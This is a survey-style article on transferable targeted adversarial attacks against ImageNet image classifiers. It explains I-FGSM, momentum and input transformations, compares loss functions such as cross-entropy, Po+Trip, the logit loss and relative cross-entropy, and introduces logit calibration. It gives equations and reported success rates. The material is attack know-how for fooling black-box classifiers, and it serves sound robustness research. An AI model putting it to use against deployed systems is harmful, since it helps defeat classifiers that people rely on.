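# Transferable targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the role of logit calibration

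## Adversarial examples and what it means for a targeted one to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In an image, the alteration is a pattern of pixel changes so faint that a person still sees a pug, for example, while the classifier outputs some other label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. If the attacker chose "sea lion" for the pug image and the classifier outputs "bulldog", the targeted attack has failed.

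Attackers usually find these patterns using a model's gradients, which measure how the output changes as each pixel changes. An attacker who cannot see inside a system has no access to its gradients, but can compute the example on a different model they can access and then try the image on the hidden one. If the hidden model also makes the intended mistake, the example has transferred.

Getting a chosen label to transfer is much harder than getting any wrong label to transfer, which is fairly easy. A good part of the research on the harder problem concerns how the attack's loss function uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class. Logit calibration, which rescales those scores inside the loss, came out of that research.

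### From an image to a label

A typical image classifier has two parts. The first is a deep network, written $\phi$, that turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. The second is a linear layer that holds a weight vector $W_i$ and a constant $b_i$ for every class $i$ and computes one score per class:

$$z_i = W_i \cdot \phi(x) + b_i$$

The score $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

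$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 105, 103 and 101 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An attacker is most interested in the logit margin, which is the logit of the target class (the class the attacker wants) minus the logit of a competitor class (any other class). The classifier predicts the target class when the target's margin over the competitor with the highest logit is positive.

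Most experiments on targeted transfer use classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. Such a classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each predicted class. The boundary between two regions lies where the logits of their two classes are equal and higher than all the others.

### Computing a targeted example

The attacker works with two models. The surrogate model $f_s$ supplies the gradients. The victim model $f_v$ is the one on which the attacker tries the finished image, without access to its gradients. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.) For an original image $x$ and a target class $t$, the attack is a constrained minimisation:

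$$x' = \underset{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(f_s(x'), t)$$

$L$ is a loss that falls as the surrogate's output shifts towards class $t$. It is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$, although the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as $p_t$ approaches 1. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the constraint limits each value separately. The usual budget is 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. This is a small change to any one pixel, but the attacker may change all of the roughly 268,000 values in a 299 by 299 colour image.

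The attacker solves this problem using only the surrogate model and relies on some resemblance between the surrogate and the victim for the adversarial example to transfer.

The standard solver is the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, write its targeted form as

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{i+1} = x'_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x'_i, t)\big)$$

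and keep the result inside the budget. In one iteration the attacker runs the current image through the surrogate, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The method then throws away the size of each derivative and keeps the sign. A positive sign means that raising the pixel would raise the loss, so the attacker lowers it by the step size $\alpha$; a negative sign means the opposite. Last, the attacker clips any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. The untargeted version has a plus where this one has a minus, and the true class in place of $t$.

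Zhao and colleagues used a step size of 2 and a budget of 16. With that budget, a pixel that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136, and eight steps in one direction take it to the edge of that range. They still ran 300 iterations. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, but targeted success on the victim model kept rising well past the 20 or fewer iterations used in earlier work.

Plain I-FGSM overfits, meaning that the changes it finds work on the surrogate but often on few other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked a large collection of transfer attacks under common settings. Untargeted I-FGSM examples computed on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time.

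Three additions address this. Momentum (MI) steps along a decaying sum of past gradients, $g_{i+1} = \mu g_i + \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_1$, which steadies the direction between iterations. Diverse input (DI) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, to keep the pattern from depending on exact pixel positions. Translation invariance (TI) smooths the gradient with a small kernel, which takes less computation than averaging the gradients of many shifted copies and serves as a substitute for it.

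MI, DI and TI together form the usual baseline for targeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues found in 2020 that DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, that MI or TI alone made little difference, and that all three together did best. Momentum had a larger effect in the untargeted results that Wang and colleagues reported in 2026, where it raised success on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. Adding random resizing raised it further to 71.0%.

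### Leaving one region, or reaching another

The basic measure of a targeted attack is the targeted success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the victim model assigns to the target class. For $N$ examples $x'_n$ with target classes $t_n$ it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f_v(x'_n) = t_n\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss (some papers count hits more generously). The untargeted rate counts every wrong class as a hit.

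The targeted rate is lower because a targeted example must meet a stricter condition on the victim's logits. An untargeted example succeeds if $z_j > z_y$ for at least one of the 999 classes other than the true class $y$. A targeted example succeeds only if $z_t > z_j$ for all 999 classes other than the target $t$. The untargeted attack can therefore move the image into the victim's region for any wrong class, while the targeted attack must move it into the region for $t$, which has to lie in a similar place for the surrogate and the victim.

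In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took a flat slice through the space of images around a photograph of an anemone fish, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random direction. For every point in the slice, they recorded the label that each of five ImageNet networks gave. The edges of the "anemone fish" region lined up well across the networks, but farther out the labels differed, even among three sizes of ResNet. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the slice, so for each network the slice contained no targeted example for at least 979 classes. These results come from one photograph and one slice, which an iterative attack can leave, but they fit the success rates that the same researchers measured.

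The experiment used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, each with a target class chosen by hand to be far in meaning from the true one. Untargeted examples computed on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Targeted examples reached the target class every time on the surrogate, but only between 0% and 4% of the time on another network. The perturbations were not especially faint, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is more than today's customary budget allows for any single pixel.

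Attacks have improved a great deal since 2016, but the gap remains. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim.

| Attack | Measured by | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation of the loss | Liu and colleagues, 2016 | 79% | 1% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks of the image) | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 96.8% | 27.2% |
| DeCoWA (warps the image elastically) | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 98.7% | 20.7% |
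| L2T (learns which transformations to combine) | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 95.1% | 80.5% |

The 2016 and 2026 rows differ in images, network weights and perturbation size, so the useful comparison is between the targeted and untargeted columns. In the 2026 rows, the targeted attacks ran for 300 iterations and the untargeted ones for 10, which should favor the targeted attacks if it favors either. L2T's targeted rate is within 15 points of its untargeted rate on this pair. Against ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture from the surrogate's, its untargeted rate is 63.2% and its targeted rate is 41.5%.

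The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target class. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues chose targets by their rank in the classifier's predictions for the original image. Their cross-entropy attack transferred 89.9% of the time when the target was the second-ranked class and 25.1% when it was the last of the 1,000. A second-ranked target is close to what an untargeted attack would have produced.

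The contrast between untargeted and targeted transfer is milder with ten classes than with 1,000. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained a surrogate and 100 victims with the same architecture and training data, varying only the random initial weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average untargeted transfer rate was 8% and the targeted rate 2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the rates were 36% and 23%. They counted a transfer as targeted if the victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, whichever label that was, which is looser than the usual definition. The CIFAR-10 figures imply that a fooled victim repeated the surrogate's mistake about 64% of the time, compared with 11% for a random pick among the nine wrong classes. That is a high level of agreement, though some of it must come from classes that are easy to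 confuse in any case.

Katzir and Elovici concluded instead that nobody can predict whether a given image will transfer. They computed matching CIFAR-10 adversarial examples on two surrogates that differed only in their initial weights. Excluding examples that fooled no victim, the two surrogates led to the same targeted outcome in just 14% of cases. They infer that transfer poses little threat from attackers who cannot risk a failed attempt. That seems right for a spy at an airport gate, but it is much less reassuring when an attacker can submit a thousand images and lose nothing if most of them fail, a situation that a success rate describes better.

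### Why examples transfer at all

It is not obvious why a perturbation computed on one network should work on another with different weights. The explanation with the most direct experimental support is that separately trained models come to rely on overlapping features. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended classifiers, lists several alternatives, including the idea that each model's adversarial examples fill a large subspace and that these subspaces partly overlap. The two explanations are compatible, since shared features would be one reason for the overlap.

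Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the claim precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers. In a problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label under the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget allows, so that $\mathbb{E}[\inf_\delta\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)] \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a small change to the image can reverse it. Ordinary training aims only at accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

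Their main experiment used targeted adversarial examples as training data. They perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a target class $t$, then relabelled it $t$. To a person, the resulting data set looks full of errors, with dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new classifier on it from scratch and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 it reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets, and 43.7% when each true class always had the same wrong target. Ordinary training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give about 10%. The second version is the stricter test despite its lower accuracy, because the visible content of each class is consistently paired with the wrong label, so learning from that content would have reduced accuracy. The classifier must therefore have learned from the perturbations, which means that a perturbation towards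 "cat" must contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

To connect this with transfer, the same researchers trained five architectures on a data set of the stricter kind, made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. The correlation is limited evidence because it rests on five architectures and one surrogate, but its direction is what we would expect if the models shared features. Ilyas and colleagues also cite a converse result by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn to generalise from them.

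The overlap is not inevitable. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), adversarial examples transferred more than 60% of the time between linear and quadratic classifiers of handwritten digits. On specially constructed data, both kinds of model were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues. In its experiments, non-robust features that were useful under one way of training (such as supervised learning, or contrastive learning, which compares images without labels) were no longer useful under another, and adversarial examples also transferred poorly between the two. The explanation can still hold for pairs of ordinary supervised classifiers, which most transfer experiments use, but these results count against the stronger view that the features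 belong to the data alone, whatever the training method.

More recently, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared models' sensitivities directly. It reports a similarity near zero between pairs of standard classifiers and a consistently positive one between pairs that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make a model robust. A plain gradient attack also transferred more successfully between the adversarially trained classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that this is because adversarially trained models rely mainly on the parts of an image that make up the object, which many models use, whereas standard models depend more on narrow cues specific to each model.

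A similarity near zero seems hard to reconcile with untargeted transfer rates of 61% to 95% between standard networks. Liu and colleagues found the same apparent conflict in 2016, when the gradients of their five networks were almost orthogonal although the boundaries near the image lined up. A plausible explanation is that the models' gradients share only a small component, which a plain attack mostly misses and random resizing helps to bring out. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

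Researchers have not settled which features a targeted example exploits. Zhao and colleagues hold that targeted transfer differs fundamentally from untargeted transfer because it depends on robust, semantic features, while non-robust ones suffice for untargeted transfer. They point out that perturbations computed with no limit on their size begin to look like the target class. But the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues were also targeted and were far too small for a person to read, yet a new classifier still learned something about the target class from them. The two kinds of transfer may therefore differ less than Zhao and colleagues suggest. Class information can even carry over between models with different lists of classes. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, perturbed images towards surrogate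 classes related to the intended class, and a victim model that shared no classes with the surrogate assigned some of them to the intended class.

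## Why cross-entropy stops improving a targeted attack, and the losses that replaced it

To find features that carry a target class from one model to another, the attacker follows the gradient of a loss on a surrogate model. With cross-entropy, the surrogate assigns the image to the target class with a probability close to 1 after a few iterations, and the many iterations after that add little to the image's success on other models. Several losses introduced since 2020 do much better. The explanation in most of the papers that introduced them is that they keep the gradient from shrinking, but this is weaker than it first appears because the usual attack ignores the gradient's size.

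### The logit margin and the gradient of cross-entropy

The logit margin of the target class $t$ over a competitor $i$ is

$$G_i = z_t - z_i = (W_t - W_i)\cdot\phi(x') + b_t - b_i$$

where $\phi(x')$ stands for the surrogate's features of the current adversarial image. Differentiating with respect to the features leaves $W_t - W_i$. This vector depends neither on the image nor on how wide the margin already is, so an attacker who maximised the margin over one fixed competitor would push the features in the same direction at every iteration.

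Cross-entropy is more complicated. Written in logits, it is

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of $z_t$ with respect to the features is $W_t$. The derivative of the second term is an average of all the weight vectors, each weighted by its class's softmax probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the two terms combine:

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial \phi} = -W_t + \sum_i p_i W_i = -\sum_i p_i\,(W_t - W_i)$$

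*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) writes the cross-entropy gradient as a sum of 999 terms, one for each class competing with the target. Moving against this gradient pushes the features along all 999 margin directions at once, each weighted by the probability the surrogate still gives that competitor. As the target's probability nears 1, the competitors' probabilities near 0 and every term shrinks.

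The size of this gradient and its direction turn out to matter in different ways, so it helps to separate them. The weights on the competitors add up to $1 - p_t$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial \phi} = -(1-p_t)\,(W_t - \bar{W}), \qquad \bar{W} = \sum_{i \ne t} \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\,W_i$$

Here $\bar{W}$ is an average of the competitors' weight vectors in which competitors with higher logits count more. The factor $1-p_t$ shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds on the surrogate, but the vector in brackets does not shrink with it.

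With a single competitor and a margin of $m$, the factor is $1/(1+e^m)$, which is about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, 0.000045 at 10 and 0.000000002 at 20. An ImageNet target class has 999 competitors. If they all had the same logit, the factor would be $999/(999+e^m)$, and the margin would have to be about 6.9 larger to give the same values, because $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$. At a margin of 6, the target class would have a probability of 0.29, and the gradient would still have 71% of its full size. A real image falls between the two cases, depending on how many competitors have logits near the highest.

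### Where the margin stops growing

To measure how the margin changes during an attack, Weng and colleagues computed 50 adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with each of three losses, over 300 iterations. They plotted the average logits of the target class and its two highest competitors, and the target's average margin over the 20 highest competitors.

Under cross-entropy, the logits and the margin rose sharply in the first few iterations and peaked. The margin then stayed flat, which Weng and colleagues call saturation. They give a margin of 10 as an example of where it begins. The logits drifted down together after the peak, which does not change the loss.

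Po+Trip, a loss from 2020, saturated slightly later than cross-entropy. Under the logit loss, which maximises the target's logit, both that logit and its margin over the top 20 competitors kept rising. The axis of the cross-entropy plot ends at about 30 and that of the logit-loss plot at about 175. The highest competitors' logits also rose considerably under the logit loss, so part of the target's gain did not widen the margin.

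The success rates follow the same order. With VGG-16 as the victim, the 2023 rates after 300 iterations were 29.1% for cross-entropy, 34.7% for Po+Trip and 62.4% for the logit loss. Three losses are too few to show that the margin causes the transfer, but saturation on the surrogate and stagnation on the victim do occur together.

### What a sign update does to a shrinking gradient

I-FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so its step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. This conflicts with the standard account that cross-entropy stalls because its gradient vanishes. The factor $1-p_t$ is positive and, by the chain rule, multiplies every pixel's derivative. Even if it shrinks them all a thousandfold, their signs stay the same, and a cross-entropy attack at iteration 300 still moves pixels by the full step size. Weng and colleagues themselves use this property elsewhere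 in their paper to explain why two losses whose gradients differ mainly by a constant factor give similar results.

Rounding is one exception, because 32-bit arithmetic turns a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 into exactly 1. The target's term in the gradient, $p_t - 1$, is then zero, and only the competitors' terms remain, which changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. With two classes, this happens at a margin of about 17, well above the 10 that Weng and colleagues mention, although individual images could reach it.

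Momentum is a more important exception, because a large gradient can outweigh a small one in the running sum. The standard formula prevents this by dividing each gradient by its overall size before adding it, so shrinkage again makes no difference.

Without the division, the early gradients dominate. Suppose the first 10 gradients have size 1 and the next 290 have size 0.0025, the two-class value at a margin of 6. The last 290 then add up to at most 0.725, while the first 10 can add up to 10. If the first 10 all have the same sign at a pixel, the later gradients cannot reverse the attack's direction there. With the division, the later gradients would outweigh the earlier ones by 290 to 10. A decay factor $\mu$ below 1 would gradually remove the old gradients from the sum, but the usual value is 1, which means no decay.

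Published descriptions of this step differ. Zhao and colleagues include the division in their momentum formula, whereas *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) adds the raw gradients. The formula does not fully establish whether the later experiments used the division, because Zhao and colleagues give the formula in their review of earlier methods and do not mention the division when they describe their own set-up. Weng and colleagues built on Zhao and colleagues' released code, so both sets of results probably use the same version of momentum.

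How to interpret those results depends on whether the code normalizes each gradient before adding it to the running sum. If it does, cross-entropy's disadvantage must come from the direction of its gradient, apart from rounding error. If the code adds raw gradients, cross-entropy is also at a disadvantage because its early gradients dominate the sum and later ones barely change it. A loss whose gradient doesn't shrink would avoid this second problem even if its gradient pointed in the same direction.

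### Noise curing and the Po+Trip loss

Li and colleagues deliberately do not divide each gradient by its norm before adding it to the momentum, because this would give a small gradient as much weight as a large one. They argue that as the gradients of cross-entropy shrink during the attack, the accumulated momentum outweighs them. Successive perturbations then become almost identical and the attack can no longer adjust, a problem they call noise curing. They argue that a fixed direction is useful in an untargeted attack, where the image only has to leave its true class, but that a targeted attack has to reach a particular region and so must keep correcting its direction.

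As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over ten images and 20 iterations. It was very high towards the end of a cross-entropy attack and lower in their own attack. But the two attacks differed in more than the loss, because by their account the cross-entropy attack rescaled its gradients and their own did not. With rescaled gradients and no decay, the twentieth gradient makes up only a twentieth of the total size added to the sum, so successive sums will tend to look alike whatever the loss.

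Their remedy was a loss based on the Poincaré distance, a measure of distance between points inside a ball of radius 1:

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

The denominator of the Poincaré distance approaches zero near the surface of the ball, so distances there grow without limit. The point $u$ is the surrogate's list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The point $v$ represents the target class, with a 1 in the target's position and 0 elsewhere. Because $v$ lies on the surface, infinitely far from everything inside, Li and colleagues subtract 0.0001 from the 1 to keep the distance finite. The gradient then grows as $u$ approaches $v$. In their test on ten images over 20 iterations, the cross-entropy gradient fell relative to its initial size, while the Poincaré gradient rose slightly.

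A second term, the triplet loss, addresses another problem they had noticed, which is that many failed examples still looked like the true class $y$ to the victim:

$$L_{Trip} = \left[D(z,t) - D(z,y) + \gamma\right]_+, \qquad D(z,k) = 1 - \frac{|z_k|}{\|z\|_2}$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The full loss, Po+Trip, is $d(u,v) + \lambda L_{Trip}$, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.007$. Substituting the definition of $D$ turns the bracket into $(|z_y| - |z_t|)/\|z\|_2 + \gamma$. The triplet term therefore becomes zero once the absolute value of the target's logit exceeds that of the true class's logit by 0.7% of the length of the logit vector. A successful attack on the surrogate is likely to reach this small lead early.

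To test the loss, Li and colleagues computed each example on five ImageNet networks together and tried it on a sixth, rotating which network they held out. With momentum, random resizing and 20 iterations, cross-entropy reached the target class on the held-out network 29.1% of the time on average. The Poincaré distance raised this to 35.9%, and adding the triplet term raised it to 38.0%, so most of the gain came from the distance. As intended, the triplet term also reduced the number of examples that the held-out network still classified correctly, which had risen with the Poincaré distance alone.

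When Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 iterations but lost by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. They suggest that the growing gradients make the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. But a sign update fixes the step size regardless of the gradient's size, which is also the objection to the vanishing-gradient explanation. Growing gradients could still do harm if momentum adds them up without normalizing them, because the latest gradient would outweigh the earlier ones and the sum would no longer keep the direction steady.

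Po+Trip might also level off for a simpler reason. Both of its terms use the logits only after dividing them by their overall size. Doubling every logit therefore doubles all the margins without changing the loss, so the loss doesn't reward a wider margin in itself. This fits the plots by Weng and colleagues, in which the margin over the top 20 competitors also saturated under Po+Trip. Li and colleagues had measured a growing gradient for the same loss, though over only 20 iterations and on a group of models. If the gradient also grows in longer runs on ResNet-50, the margin can saturate without a shrinking gradient.

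### The logit loss and the number of iterations

Zhao and colleagues took a more direct approach and removed softmax from the loss altogether:

$$L_{Logit} = -z_t$$

The derivative of the logit loss with respect to $z_t$ is $-1$ throughout the attack, compared with $-1 + p_t$ for cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the features is also constant, at $-W_t$. The gradient with respect to the pixels still changes as the image changes, but it has no factor that shrinks towards zero as the target class's probability approaches 1.

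The table gives their 2020 results for two pairs of models. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network whose layers directly receive the outputs of many earlier layers.

| Surrogate → victim | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
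| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | Po+Trip | 10.1% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | Logit loss | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |

On the first pair, the three losses are within three points of each other after 20 iterations and 30 points apart after 300. Earlier researchers stopped much sooner, so they were comparing unfinished attacks, and a loss that improved quickly at first could look better than one that would eventually do much better. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a real attacker has no reason to stop so soon. Their 300-iteration runs took about three seconds per image on a single GPU.

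The benefits of more iterations and a better loss depend on each other. Between iterations 100 and 300 on the first pair, cross-entropy gained about three points, while the logit loss gained nine. Running cross-entropy for longer would have brought some improvement and then a plateau.

Both attacks performed equally well on the surrogate, according to Zhao and colleagues, but the logit loss gave the target class a much higher probability and rank on the victim. An attacker who looked only at success on the surrogate would therefore see no reason to prefer one loss to the other.

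The logit loss does not always beat cross-entropy. When Zhao and colleagues chose targets by rank, it succeeded 83.8% of the time for the second-ranked class, six points below cross-entropy, but 52.8% for the lowest-ranked class, about twice cross-entropy's rate. This makes sense if a second-ranked target needs only a small change to cross a nearby decision boundary, while a distant one needs a strong and general resemblance to the target class. The logit loss is also limited by an unsuitable surrogate. It succeeded 2.9% of the time against ResNet-50, compared with 2.4% for cross-entropy, when the surrogate was Inception-v3, a convolutional network that combines filters of several sizes.

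Another of their experiments suggests that the logit loss does put more of the target class into the perturbation. They computed one perturbation per target class, starting from a plain grey image so that it could not rely on the details of a particular photograph. They then added each perturbation to 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, the cross-entropy perturbations produced the target class 20.1% of the time, and the logit-loss perturbations 65.9%. On ResNet-50, the rates were 9.2% and 22.8%.

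Changes to the input have since improved targeted attacks further. When transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the logit loss reached a 62.7% success rate in 2020, and L2T, which transforms the input, scored about 18 points higher in the 2026 benchmark. The set-ups differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to progress.

### Which competitors the attack pushes against

The logit loss includes only the target class's logit, so nothing in it explicitly stops other logits from rising too. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) identifies the source class, the true class of the original image, as the main danger because its logit may rise along with the target's. The paper proposes a balanced logit loss that raises the target logit while suppressing the source logit.

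The same study also proposes an adversarial optimisation scheme for the older losses. The scheme transforms the surrogate's logits before they enter the loss, to try to correct both the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy and the growing gradient of Po+Trip. The study reports that this scheme considerably improves targeted transfer, and finds its methods effective on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for low-ranked targets. Changing the logits alone helps both losses, even though their gradients supposedly fail in opposite ways.

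In 2022, Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, had arrived at a loss close to the logit loss from a different problem. They wanted an untargeted attack that would push the true class as far down the classifier's ranking as possible, instead of merely out of first place. Their relative cross-entropy subtracts the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes. In its targeted form it is

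$$L_{RCE} = L_{CE}(t) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{CE}(k)$$

Every cross-entropy term contains the same $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so these parts cancel and leave

$$L_{RCE} = -\left(z_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\right)$$

Minimising relative cross-entropy is therefore the same as maximising the target's logit margin over the mean of all classes. The loss's gradient with respect to the logits is constant, as with the logit loss. Zhang and colleagues also found that a classifier's logits sum to nearly zero in the vast majority of cases, for both ordinary and adversarial images. In those cases, the mean is close to zero and the loss is close to $-z_t$. They describe the targeted transfer of relative cross-entropy as comparable to that of the logit loss.

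The logit loss raises the target's logit. If the mean of all the logits stays near zero, this must widen the target's margin over that mean. The margin over the highest competitor may not widen, and in the plots by Weng and colleagues, the logits of the two highest competitors rise along with the target's.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that directly tests the vanishing-gradient explanation, although they did not design it for that purpose. They compared cross-entropy, Po+Trip and relative cross-entropy under plain I-FGSM, then with momentum (MI), random resizing (DI) and smoothing (TI) added. The table shows the results for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 200 iterations. The rank is the target class's average position in the victim's predictions, where 1 is best and 1,000 is worst.

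| Loss | Plain I-FGSM: success | Plain I-FGSM: rank | MI, DI and TI: success | MI, DI and TI: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5% | 321 | 38.2% | 22 |
| Po+Trip | 1.6% | 236 | 55.3% | 14 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 3.9% | 161 | 70.2% | 4.5 |

The plain attack keeps no running sum that early gradients could dominate, and the size of the gradient doesn't affect the step. The losses still came out in the same order. Success rates were very low, at 5 of 1,000 images for cross-entropy and 39 for relative cross-entropy, but the ranks showed the same pattern. On ResNet-152, a deeper relative of the surrogate, relative cross-entropy reached 9.9% and cross-entropy 1.0%. The gradient's direction must account for these differences, unless the plain attack pushed the target's probability so close to 1 that rounding interfered. The results with momentum are harder to interpret because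 a running sum dominated by early gradients could add to the effect.

The C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, essentially maximises the target's margin over the highest competitor, so its gradient does not fade while the margin is below any cap the attacker has set. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues reported that it did 20% worse on average than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They suspect that suppressing other classes leaves the target with a lower logit. If the C&W loss they tested had no cap, or a high one, this is further evidence that keeping the gradient large is not enough.

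Cross-entropy and the C&W loss both push mainly against the competitors that currently have the highest logits on the surrogate. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the target at 5, the second class makes up 88% of the average $\bar{W}$ in the cross-entropy gradient and the third 12%. This ratio depends on the difference between the two competitors' logits, so it would be the same if the target's logit were 50. The C&W loss pushes against the highest competitor alone. Relative cross-entropy gives all competitors equal weight, and the logit loss leaves them out.

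Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument in geometric terms. In their account, the direction of a cross-entropy or C&W update depends on the decision boundary nearest the current image, whereas relative cross-entropy always pushes in the same direction. They add that this can make relative cross-entropy slower in the first iterations. The argument plausibly extends to transfer. The highest-scoring competing classes at a given step may reflect peculiarities of the surrogate, so pushing against them would be partly wasted on a victim that confuses different classes, though no experiment here isolates that mechanism.

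This reading need not conflict with the balanced logit loss, which suppresses one competitor, the source class. The source class differs from the class the surrogate ranks second because the photograph still shows it, so any competent victim model will have evidence for it. Li and colleagues also added the triplet term with the source class in mind.

The number of classes also seems to matter. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, which transferred attacks from one ResNet to a smaller one, cross-entropy with momentum already reached the target class 93.4% of the time and relative cross-entropy 94.6%, so there was little room for any loss to do better. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 11.4% and 22.2%.

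Zhang and colleagues show that C&W and relative cross-entropy are both limiting cases of ordinary cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by a very small constant before softmax brings cross-entropy close to C&W, and dividing them by a very large constant brings it close to relative cross-entropy.

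## Logit calibration: temperature, margin, angle and normalised forms

Dividing the logits by a moderate constant gives a loss between C&W and relative cross-entropy. In 2023, Weng and colleagues tested such constants and two other ways of rescaling the logits, and called all three logit calibration. With ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adversarial examples made with these losses transferred more often than those made with the logit loss, but the improvement was much smaller than the logit loss's improvement over cross-entropy.

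### Two meanings of calibration

Logit calibration is easy to confuse with confidence calibration, which is older and better known. A classifier's confidence is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of 1,000 photographs that it labels with a probability of 0.8, it should get about 800 right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but less well calibrated.

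Temperature scaling is a simple calibration method that divides all the logits by a positive constant $T$ after training. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, as *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) notes, and a $T$ above 1 brings their probabilities closer together. The usual way to choose $T$ is to maximise the model's likelihood on held-out data (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). Scaling does not change the order of the logits, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

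In logit calibration, the attacker divides the surrogate's logits by $T$ in the same way, but only inside the attack's loss. The aim is to get a more useful gradient, so the attacker judges a value of $T$ by the targeted success rate on victim models rather than by the accuracy of the resulting probabilities. Weng and colleagues took the idea from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one's probabilities and a high temperature makes those probabilities more even.

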